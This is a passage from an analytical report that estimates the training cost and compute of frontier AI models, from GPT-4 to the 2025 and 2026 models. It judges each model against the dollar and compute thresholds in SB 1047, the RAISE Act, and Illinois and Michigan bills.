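start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

For Nvidia chips, the researchers count the years from 90 days after the chip went on sale, to allow for delivery. They then work out how much of the start value the run uses up:

hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

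A year has 8,760 hours, so the term in parentheses converts chip-hours into chip-years. The last two factors multiply to about 0.32, the share of its value that a chip would lose in a year if it kept losing value at its initial rate. The actual loss over a year is 28 percent, because the value falls more slowly as it shrinks. The difference is small for runs of a few months. The shortcut lets an analyst use chip-hours without knowing the number of chips or the length of the run.

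Electricity comes last:

energy cost = chip-hours × maximum power per chip × average share of that power × data center overhead × price per kilowatt-hour

The power figure includes each chip's share of its server's power. Cottier and colleagues assume that Nvidia hardware draws 75 percent of its maximum power on average. They add 10 percent for cooling and power distribution in the largest companies' data centers, and 25 percent in other data centers.

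Suppose that Meta's H100s cost $50,000 each, including networking, and were a year old when training began. Each chip would then have been worth about $36,200 and losing about $1.33 in value per hour. Over 30.84 million chip-hours, the hardware cost comes to $41 million. If each chip's share of a server draws at most 1.3 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, energy adds less than $3 million, for a total of about $44 million. Epoch AI estimates the model's amortized cost at $50 million in 2023 dollars.

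Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, cloud rental estimates were about twice as high as amortized ones on average. Cloud prices cover the provider's buildings, staff, idle chips and profit. The researchers prefer the amortized method for frontier models because most developers own their hardware or rent it under private agreements. But amortized cost leaves out the data center building, maintenance, operations staff and interest on loans, so a developer's real cost probably lies between the two estimates.

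The average ratio is also too rough to classify a model near the threshold, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate for that model gives exactly $100 million.

The assumption of steady depreciation looks less safe than it did in 2024. Under the formula, an H100 from the first deliveries would have kept only about 35 percent of its value by March 2026. SemiAnalysis reported at that time that some customers were renewing H100 rentals at the same price they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Chips that rent for as much as they did when new have probably not lost two-thirds of their value, although a high rent does not prove a high resale price. When Cottier and colleagues tested other depreciation rates, raising the rate to 0.18 increased costs by 10 percent on average, and lowering it to 0.10 reduced them by 15 percent. These changes are smaller than one might expect because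 faster depreciation also lowers the hardware's starting value.

Google did not sell its chips, called TPUs, during the period of the study, so they had no sale price to start from. Cottier and colleagues estimated what each chip cost to make and what a comparable Nvidia chip would have sold for, then took the geometric mean of the two, about $5,000 per chip. This makes Google's amortized costs look low. The market-price rule in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act would have removed this advantage.

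### Checks against known costs

Developers rarely publish both their chip-hours and what they spent. Cottier and colleagues found two models from 2022 with enough information for a check: BLOOM-176B, trained by an international research collaboration, and Meta's OPT-175B.

BLOOM's developers reported a cost of $3 million, but that included experiments. The final run used 37 percent of the project's energy. Assigning that run the same share of the project's €3 million grant gives a cost of about $1.2 million. The cloud estimate of $2 million was about two-thirds above that figure, and the amortized estimate of $0.8 million was about one-third below it.

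Meta mentioned a cluster cost of $2,500 per hour in its training log for OPT-175B, which comes to $1.98 million over 793.5 hours. The cloud estimate of $1.5 million was 25 percent below that, and the amortized estimate of $0.7 million was 65 percent below.

| Model | Cost from developers' figures | Cloud estimate | Amortized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | About $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |
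| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

The checks show that both methods give the right order of magnitude, but not which is better. The amortized estimate was too low both times, while the cloud estimate was too high once and too low once. The known costs are also uncertain, because BLOOM's depends on the assumption that spending followed energy use, and OPT's on an approximate hourly figure in a log. Both runs also used chips older than the H100 and cost less than a fiftieth of the legal threshold.

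Because SB 1047 uses market prices, a cloud estimate that misses what a developer actually spent can still be right under the bill.

### Development cost

To estimate the computing used over a model's whole development, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the computing for the final training run by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. The factor covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They based the factor on a few cases. OPT's developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and about 63 percent of the computing for BLOOM went to smaller versions of the model. Training the smaller published versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 added 14 percent, which is a minimum because it leaves out failures and other experiments.

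Newer evidence suggests the factor may now be much higher. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, which implies a factor of about 10. Their estimate covers the whole company, though, including research for models OpenAI had not yet released.

Cottier and colleagues then added the cost of researchers, engineers and managers. They counted the contributors listed in each model's paper and estimated the share of time each had spent on it, with a median of 20 percent for most models. They estimated annual pay, including company shares, at $210,000 to $690,000, with a median of $330,000. For the four models they studied this way (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total amortized development cost, or 19 to 33 percent without the shares. Gemini Ultra had the highest percentage, partly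 because its paper lists 941 contributors and partly because Google's use of its own chips lowered the estimated hardware cost.

Multiplying Epoch AI's $50 million estimate for the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B by the median factor gives $110 million. If staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, the full development cost would be about $155 million to $215 million. That is well above a $100 million threshold, although the final run alone would fall below it under the same method of valuing hardware.

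### Matching the methods to the bills

| Definition | Closest method | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Cloud rental cost | Whether to use contract prices, on-demand prices or a mixture |
| RAISE Act as passed | Cloud rental cost of the final run | Which published US prices to include and how to weight them |
| Illinois HB 3506 as introduced | Cloud rental cost | Which price to use, and from what date |
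| Illinois HB 3506 as amended, Michigan HB 4668 | Cloud rental cost | Whether to include experiments and failed runs |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Cloud rental or amortized cost | What "compute cost" means |
| FRONTIER Act, $1 billion spending test | Development cost | How to divide spending that serves several purposes |

Under the Michigan bill and the amended Illinois bill, counting experiments would matter more than most disputes about price. If development took 2.2 times as much computing as the final training run, Llama 3.1 405B required about 68 million chip-hours, and the price per chip-hour at which its cost reaches $100 million falls from $3.24 to $1.47. Almost any H100 price from 2023 or 2024 would then put Meta over $100 million, provided that enough of the work fell within the same 12 months.

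Developers' incentives also differ from bill to bill. Under SB 1047, a company that wanted to avoid the safety duties had a reason to choose the lowest defensible price, such as a one-year contract rate. Illinois's SB 3444 offers liability protection to developers of models that qualify, so a company whose model fell short of 10^26 operations would have a reason to choose the highest defensible price. For Llama 3.1 405B, the developer could use the market index, which gives $178 million, instead of the amortized cost of $50 million.

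## Judging the models of 2023 and 2024

None of the leading models of 2023 and 2024 meets a joint test like SB 1047's, because none appears to have used 10^26 operations. Under a dollar-only test, like the one in the original Illinois bill, the answer depends on how computing is priced. No model's estimated amortized cost reaches $100 million. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-2 pass if the test uses cloud rental cost, but GPT-4 falls short.

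OpenAI and Google do not disclose precise training costs (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*), so these verdicts rest on outside estimates. The compute and amortized cost figures in the table are from Epoch AI. The cloud figures, which Stanford's AI Index produced with Epoch AI, are from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The last column uses cloud rental cost, as the Illinois bill did.

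| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Amortized cost | Cloud rental cost | Joint test | Dollar-only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | $40 million | $79 million | No | No |
| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | 7.3×10^24 | $5 million | $29 million | No | No |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8×10^24 | $10 million | $26 million | No | No |
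| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | $30 million | $192 million | No | Yes |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1×10^25 | $10 million | $41 million | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | $50 million | $170 million | No | Yes |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0×10^25 | $30 million | $107 million | No | Yes |

### The compute condition

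Gemini Ultra came closest to the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, at 50 percent. Llama 3.1 405B reached 38 percent, Grok-2 30 percent and GPT-4 about 20 percent. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its dataset above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The dataset has compute estimates for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period are probably publicly known, but it may not be possible to estimate their compute.

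The estimate for Gemini Ultra is among the less certain. Epoch AI based it on the model's benchmark scores and what is known about Google's hardware, and earlier estimates ran as high as 9×10^25. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models of known size, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. The method put DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, at 4.6 times its true compute. If Gemini Ultra's true compute is a little more than twice the estimate, the model used over 10^26 operations and, at cloud prices, would meet the joint test.

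A few systems from late 2024 have no single published estimate of training compute. For Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video generator, Epoch AI gives a range from 10^24 to 10^26, with a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is higher. OpenAI's o1, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, probably started from GPT-4o. Epoch AI assumes that this extra training added between 1 and 30 percent to the base model's compute. Adding 30 percent to its high estimate for GPT-4o, 5×10^25, gives only 6.5×10^25. Google's video model Veo 2 has no numerical estimate, so whether it qualifies remains open.

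### How firm the dollar verdicts are

Dividing each model's cloud cost by its compute gives a price of about $3.60 to $4.50 per 10^18 operations for the five largest models in the table. At those prices, a training run reaches $100 million after 2.2×10^25 to 2.8×10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the compute threshold. Three models therefore pass the dollar-only test but fail the joint test by a wide margin.

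Some models' estimated costs are much closer to the $100 million threshold than others. Grok-2 would drop below it if chip rents were 7 percent lower than the estimate assumes. Rents would have to be 41 percent lower for Llama 3.1 405B to drop below it, and 48 percent lower for Gemini Ultra. GPT-4 would reach $100 million if rents were 27 percent higher.

GPT-4's "no" is the least certain in the table. The cloud estimates are usually based on prices for three-year commitments, and a market average that included shorter rentals would be higher. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on the A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100. The A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, so at 35 percent utilization the run took about 53 million chip-hours. The $79 million estimate then works out to $1.48 per chip-hour, and the cost would reach $100 million at $1.87. An analyst who found that the average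 A100 rented for $2 in 2022, when OpenAI trained the model, would change the "no" to a "yes."

The amortized figures are rough estimates. Cottier and colleagues give a 90 percent range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on Nvidia chips, and 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on Google's chips.

| Model | Amortized cost | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $40 million | $12 million to $160 million |
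| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $30 million | $6 million to $150 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $50 million | $15 million to $200 million |
| Grok-2 | $30 million | $9 million to $120 million |
| Mistral Large | $10 million | $3 million to $40 million |

The first four ranges all include $100 million. Llama 3.1's true range is narrower because Meta published the number of chip-hours, which is usually the largest source of error. Mistral Large's entire range is well below the threshold.

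SB 1047 would also have applied to models still in training, so a list of released models may be incomplete. According to the AI Index, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in July 2024 that training runs costing around $1 billion were already underway. At $3.60 to $4.50 per 10^18 operations, $1 billion pays for 2.2×10^26 to 2.8×10^26 operations, which is enough to meet both conditions. Amodei did not say whose runs he meant, so his statement can't be tied to a particular model.

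### Why Gemini Ultra's cost varies so much

Gemini Ultra has the highest cloud cost in the table, but its amortized cost is lower than GPT-4's. Its cloud cost is 6.4 times its amortized cost, compared with about 2 times for GPT-4, 3.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.6 for Grok-2. The ratio is 5.8 for PaLM 2, the other Google model in the table.

Google designs its own chips and pays roughly what they cost to produce, while other developers pay Nvidia's prices, directly or through a cloud company. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the TPU v4, the chip used to train Gemini Ultra, cost $2,203 to manufacture, and that an Nvidia chip with the same performance would have sold for $12,119. The first figure leaves out Google's research and development, and the second includes a markup that Google does not pay, so they used the geometric mean of the two, $5,176.

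Because electricity is a small part of the total, the amortized cost rises or falls almost in proportion to the value assigned to the chips. Valuing Google's chips at their manufacturing cost alone lowers Gemini Ultra's amortized cost from $30 million to about $13 million, while valuing them at the price of an equivalent Nvidia chip raises it to about $70 million. At the Nvidia price, the cloud estimate is only 2.7 times the amortized cost, in line with the other developers' models. So the unusually large gap between Gemini Ultra's two estimates comes mostly from how Google's chips are valued, and the rest is the ordinary difference between owning hardware and renting it.

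A TPU v4 peaks at 275 trillion operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization the run would have taken about 126 million chip-hours. The amortized estimate works out to $0.24 per chip-hour and the cloud estimate to $1.52. The run would reach $100 million at about $0.79 per chip-hour. The Illinois bill uses cloud prices, so the $192 million estimate applies regardless of what Google spent.

### The conflicting figures for GPT-4

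Published figures for the cost of GPT-4 run from $40 million to $800 million. Most of them are compatible, because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $40 million | Hardware value used up in the final training run, plus electricity |
| $79 million | Renting the chips for the final training run |
| $90 million | Hardware value used up over the model's whole development |
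| More than $100 million | Sam Altman's answer to a question about the cost; he did not say what it included |
| About $140 million to $190 million | Hardware, electricity and research staff over the whole development |
| About $500 million | Buying the hardware, plus staff, power and other operating costs during development |
| $800 million | Buying the hardware, including servers and networking |

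The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Asked at an MIT event in April 2023 whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, he said it had cost more and did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Many later articles treat this as the price of the training run, but Altman could have meant either the final run or the model's full development. Denain and Wu point out that people who talk about the cost of training a model often mean only the final run, and that the full cost of developing it is much higher.

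The breakdown by Cottier and colleagues suggests that his remark fits GPT-4's development cost. They estimate that OpenAI used up $90 million worth of hardware over the whole project, compared with $4 million for GPT-3, and they counted 284 contributors, up from 25. For the four models they studied this way, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total development cost. If GPT-4 was within that range, its total was between about $140 million and $190 million. Excluding staff equity, it was between about $120 million and $150 million, which is still "more than" $100 million.

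Alternatively, OpenAI may have paid more for the final run than the cloud estimate assumes, and 27 percent more would have been enough to reach $100 million. Altman's remark is too vague to rule this out. It also cannot settle the dollar-only verdict, because a test based on market prices needs the number of chip-hours, which he did not give.

The $800 million figure is what it would have cost to buy the whole cluster. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues add servers and networking, for a total of about $30,600 per chip, or $800 million for roughly 26,000 chips. OpenAI trained on Microsoft's cloud and probably never paid that sum.

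The half-billion-dollar estimate also counts the purchase of the hardware, and adds salaries, electricity and other operating costs during development. It is based partly on a leaked OpenAI budget for 2022, the year of the training run, which projected $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff. That budget covered the entire company, so some of the money went to other projects. The estimate includes more kinds of spending than the $800 million estimate but is lower, partly because it assumes that chips make up about 70 percent of a cluster's cost, while the $800 million estimate implies about 49 percent.

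The argument for counting the hardware's full purchase price is that the lowest rental rates go only to customers who commit for several years. Such a contract lasts for much of the hardware's useful life, so it resembles a purchase on credit. Counting only three months of it therefore understates what a company has to risk to build a model. The bills, however, value only the computing that went into the model.

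### Anthropic's Claude models

Anthropic released the Claude 3 family in March 2024 in three sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that training Opus, the largest, took 1.6×10^25 operations, and describes its compute as similar to GPT-4's. No cloud estimate is available, but at $3.60 to $4.50 per 10^18 operations, the run would have cost $58 million to $72 million. Opus therefore fails both tests, and the two smaller models presumably cost less.

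Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is harder to judge. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that it "cost a few $10M's to train", but declined to give an exact number. He also denied a rumor that Anthropic had used a larger or more expensive model to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.6×10^25 operations. At the same prices as before, that would have cost between $130 million and $162 million, several times what Amodei's phrase suggests.

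The two can be reconciled. Amodei wrote that the training took place nine to twelve months earlier, which means early 2024. If Anthropic used H100s in BF16 at 40 percent utilization, 3.6×10^25 operations would have taken about 25 million chip-hours. One-year contracts at that time cost $2.50 to $3.10 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $63 million to $78 million. A large customer with a better contract could have paid $50 million or less. Anthropic may also have used less compute than estimated from benchmarks.

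At SemiAnalysis's market index price of $5.78 for the first quarter of 2024, however, the same run costs $146 million. Like Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes the dollar-only test at the index price but fails it at contract prices. Amodei's statement is good evidence of what Anthropic spent, although he had a reason to stress how little Sonnet cost, since he was arguing that the cost gap between American and Chinese models was smaller than people believed. Under the Illinois bill, though, Anthropic's actual spending would not decide whether Sonnet meets the definition. There is little doubt that Sonnet fails the joint test, because passing would require nearly three times the compute Epoch AI estimates it used.

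### Other models without a cloud estimate

The table lists Epoch AI's compute figures for other large models of the period and a rough cost for each, calculated at the same $3.60 to $4.50 per 10^18 operations.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Approximate rental cost | Dollar-only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 1.6×10^25 | $58 million to $72 million | No |
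| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 1.6×10^25 | $58 million to $72 million | No |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8×10^25 | $65 million to $81 million | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 2.1×10^25 | $76 million to $95 million | Probably not |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 2.2×10^25 | $79 million to $99 million | Probably not |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5×10^25 | $90 million to $113 million | Too close to call |
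| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.6×10^25 | $130 million to $162 million | Depends on the price |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 3.6×10^25 | $130 million to $162 million | Depends on the price |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8×10^25 | $137 million to $171 million | Depends on the price |

None of these models comes near the compute threshold, so all of them fail the joint test. The cost verdicts in the lower half of the table are weakly supported. Epoch AI says GPT-4o's training compute could be anywhere from 10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP. Its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 training spending also assumed much lower rental prices, of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. At those prices and 40 percent utilization in BF16, GPT-4o would have cost $40 million to $80 million, below the $100 million threshold.

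Mistral Large, whose estimates are in the first table, is a clearer case because it would fail the dollar-only test even if its true cost were twice its $41 million cloud estimate. Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute from a known training cost and the rates of Scaleway, a French cloud company, so the compute figure is not independent evidence of the cost. But The Economist's *Meet the French start up hoping to take on OpenAI* reported that Mistral's latest model had cost much less than the $100 million attributed to GPT-4, and credited the company's careful selection of training data.

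### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and said the model cost $5.6 million to train. The figure became famous the following month, when many people took it to mean that DeepSeek had matched American models for a tiny fraction of the cost.

DeepSeek's figure is a cloud rental cost for one run. Data Center Dynamics called it imprecise because DeepSeek did not rent the servers and had carried out other training runs. According to the AI Index, critics who add salaries, hardware purchases and research arrive at a much higher development cost. Amodei rounded the figure to $6 million and accepted it as the cost of the run itself, though he cautioned that outsiders can check the model's size but not the amount of training data. He distinguished that cost from the company's total spending, and estimated that the 50,000 Nvidia Hopper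 chips DeepSeek reportedly had, from the generation that includes the H100, cost about $1 billion.

These objections matter less for the bills than for the debate about who is ahead. The cost of renting computing power for the final training run is close to the measure that SB 1047 and the RAISE Act called for. Rental prices would have to be about 18 times higher for DeepSeek-V3 to cost $100 million, and the disputed price estimates don't differ by that much.

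The model is also far below the compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, about the going rate at the end of 2024, $5.6 million pays for 2.8 million chip-hours. Even if every chip had run at the H100's full 8-bit speed the whole time, which never happens in practice, the total would have been 2×10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 therefore fails both tests, and it is one of the few models from these years for which the result is the same under every method.

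DeepSeek as a company could still have qualified as a large developer under a bill like Michigan's, which sets minimums of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total within 12 months. DeepSeek-V3 narrowly exceeds the first minimum. At $2 per chip-hour, the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had would rent for about $880 million a year, though some were weaker versions that would rent for less. If the reports were right and experiments counted, the company would have met the $100 million requirement by using as little as a ninth of that capacity to develop its models.

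## Judging the models of 2025 and 2026

xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4 clearly meet a joint test like SB 1047's, and they are the first models to do so. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably meets it too, as do the flagship models of 2026, although the evidence for those is mostly indirect. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are borderline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Behemoth and the leading Chinese models of 2025 fall short.

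Dropping the operations threshold would change the result for fewer models than it did among earlier ones, because computing became cheaper. Renting enough computing for 10^18 operations cost about $3.60 to $4.50 for the largest models of 2023 and 2024, but about $0.98 for Grok 4. The cost is $1.40 on an H100 that rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent utilization in BF16. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run reaches $100 million just as it reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations, while at $1.40 it reaches $100 million at about 7×10^25.

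The table sorts the models by verdict. Costs marked "about" use a price of $1.00 to $1.40 per 10^18 operations.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental cost | Joint test | Dollar-only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0×10^26 | $490 million | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26 | About $460 million to $640 million | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 1.2×10^26 to 5.6×10^26 from hardware, 6.4×10^25 from benchmarks | $130 million to $1.2 billion | Probably | Yes |
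| GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | Indirect evidence | Indirect evidence | Probably | Probably |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5 to 5.2 | Anthropic | Indirect evidence | Indirect evidence | Probably | Probably |
| Gemini 4 | Google DeepMind | Indirect evidence | Indirect evidence | Probably | Probably |
| Grok 4.5 and later | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Indirect evidence | Indirect evidence | Probably | Probably |
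| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26, range 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 | About $150 million to $210 million | Borderline | Probably |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Less than GPT-4.5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Borderline | Borderline |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | Probably above 10^25 | Indirect evidence | Borderline | Borderline |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2×10^25 | About $52 million to $73 million | No | Probably not |
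| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0×10^25 | About $50 million to $70 million | Probably not | Probably not |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4×10^25 | A few tens of millions of dollars | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | About 3×10^24 | Under $15 million | No | No |

### Grok-3 and Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. With rents mostly between $1.90 and $2.20 per H100-hour, the median cost is $490 million. The cost would reach $100 million at a rent of about $0.41 per H100-hour, less than a third of the cheapest marketplace rate in July 2026.

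Epoch AI also calculated the amortized cost, including electricity. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplied that by 2.03 to include servers and networking, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three quarters for average use. Over 246 million chip-hours, that is about 310 gigawatt-hours. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost $25 million to $62 million, so most of the amortized cost is hardware.

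The amortized total is also $490 million. For earlier models, the rental estimate was usually at least twice the amortized one, but one-year H100 rents had fallen to around $2 an hour by the end of 2024. Both methods start from the same 246 million chip-hours, so the match does not independently confirm the estimate.

Those chip-hours are the weak point, because Epoch AI based them on what is known about Grok-3's training and on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up for Grok 4. Epoch AI says that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant. To perform 5×10^26 operations in 246 million hours, the chips would also have had to run at 57 percent of their peak BF16 speed, above the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI considers typical. Either xAI did some of the work in a faster 8-bit format, or one of the figures is inaccurate. Stanford HAI puts the run's carbon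 emissions at 72,816 tons, less than half of Epoch AI's 154,000, although different assumptions about the power supply could explain that gap.

Errors of that size would not put Grok 4 below either threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost less than $100 million only if its chip-hours were overestimated by a factor of almost five, and it would fall below 10^26 operations only if those were overestimated by a factor of five.

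Grok-3, released in February 2025, is nearly as clear a case. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6×10^26 FLOP and labels the figure "high-precision," as it does for Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate for Grok 4 depends on the Grok-3 estimate, so a large error in the latter would probably affect both.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI had more evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost directly from hardware. It gave a range for each quantity, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of what it considered likely. It based the cluster figures partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. Training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

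The middle column below is the geometric mean of the other two, and the last row assumes 40 percent utilization in BF16.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Rental cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |
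| Operations | 1.2×10^26 | 2.6×10^26 | 5.6×10^26 |

GPT-4.5 therefore meets the cost condition across the whole range. The extremes are unlikely, since they require all three quantities to be low or all three to be high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is an 80 percent chance that the cost was between about $205 million and $750 million, and less than a 1 percent chance that it was under $100 million. Even with the fewest chip-hours, the cost would be under $100 million only if the price per chip-hour were below $1.16, and one-year contracts were priced at $2.20 to $2.50 when training began.

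It is less certain whether GPT-4.5 used 10^26 operations. The hardware figures suggest that it did. At 40 percent utilization, even the smallest cluster and the shortest run give 1.2×10^26. That combination falls below the threshold only if utilization is about 30 percent, which gives 9.2×10^25. But Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4×10^25 operations, estimated from benchmark scores. If that estimate is right, GPT-4.5 fails the joint test despite costing well over $100 million.

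The hardware estimate deserves more weight. The benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and GPT-4.5 would be over the threshold if the method underestimated it by a factor of only 1.6. The method also underestimates models that perform poorly for their size, and there is some evidence that GPT-4.5 did. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a Claude Sonnet model from 2024. GPT-4.5 therefore probably meets the joint test.

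### Did GPT-5 use less training compute?

It very likely did, if only the final training run counts. That broke a pattern in which OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern, its pretraining would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer, and the model would have passed the joint test easily.

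Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Until 2024, developers of most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering. With these techniques, a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Because post-training still used little compute, expanding it was a better use of scarce chips than another enormous pretraining run.

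OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or kept expanding the post-training of a smaller model until it had used as much computing as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the spare computing for experiments, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore expanded post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released GPT-5 in August 2025.

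Epoch AI illustrates the savings by comparing a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training to one that needs only $20 million and $2 million. These are round numbers, and the $22 million total is not an estimate of GPT-5's cost. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI says GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million. Post-training was also growing quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million would become $200 million in eight months, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran into limits.

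The comparison with GPT-4.5 gives an upper limit on GPT-5's training compute, but no useful lower limit. If GPT-4.5 used 2.6×10^26 operations, GPT-5 could have used half as many and still met the compute condition. However, Epoch AI's remark that most leading models up to September 2025 used less than three times GPT-4's compute suggests that GPT-5 may not have met it. Three times GPT-4's estimated compute is 6.3×10^25 operations. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 among these models, so o3 probably fails the joint test, but it does not list GPT-5.

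GPT-5 is borderline, and whether it qualifies could depend on what counts as training. If OpenAI used a larger model to generate training data for GPT-5, including that computing would raise the training cost. Counting experiments would raise it further, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's development as a whole probably took more computing than GPT-4.5's.

### Anthropic's Claude models of 2025

Anthropic addressed both conditions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a note published by Willison (2025), a writer reported that Anthropic had told him the model would not be considered a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that training used 3.4×10^25 operations, within a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement but is not independent evidence for it, because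 Epoch AI derived the estimate from the reported cost.

There is much less evidence about the two Claude 4 models released in May 2025. Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thinks probably used 1×10^25 to 4×10^25 operations, and assumed that Sonnet 4 was somewhat larger. It thinks training Opus 4, which is larger still, probably took between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26, a range with a geometric mean of 10^26. Epoch AI's list gives a single figure for Opus 4 of 1.5×10^26, which it labels "speculative." Given the error range it attaches to speculative estimates, that figure implies about a 58 percent chance that Opus 4 exceeded 10^26.

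Sonnet 4, at 5×10^25 FLOP, probably fails both tests. But at the H100 market index price for the second quarter of 2025, $3.34 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $117 million, so whether it passes a dollar-only test depends on the price used.

Later Opus models may be built on the same pretraining run as Opus 4. A LessWrong contributor guessed this about Opus 4.8 in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, partly because Anthropic had not changed its prices. The contributor acknowledged evidence against the guess, and Anthropic could also have kept its prices after a new run of similar size. If the guess is right, Opus 4.8 is at least as likely as Opus 4 to exceed 10^26, because later reinforcement learning adds to the total training compute.

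### Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 and Llama 4 Behemoth

Epoch AI could not infer Gemini 2.5 Pro's training compute from its benchmark scores, because the model does extra computing when it answers a question, which raises its scores without more training. Epoch AI instead reasoned that the underlying model was probably at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that Google had enough chips for a training run of that scale. It estimates that Gemini 1.5 Pro took 1.6×10^25 operations to train. This supports a minimum of about 10^25 operations for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a tenth of the compute threshold.

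Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 are both borderline. Gemini Ultra used an estimated 5×10^25 FLOP, so Google needed only to double its compute to reach the threshold, and Gemini 3 came about two years later. But OpenAI and Anthropic were getting better results from smaller runs in the same period, so the time between models is weak evidence on its own that Google crossed the threshold.

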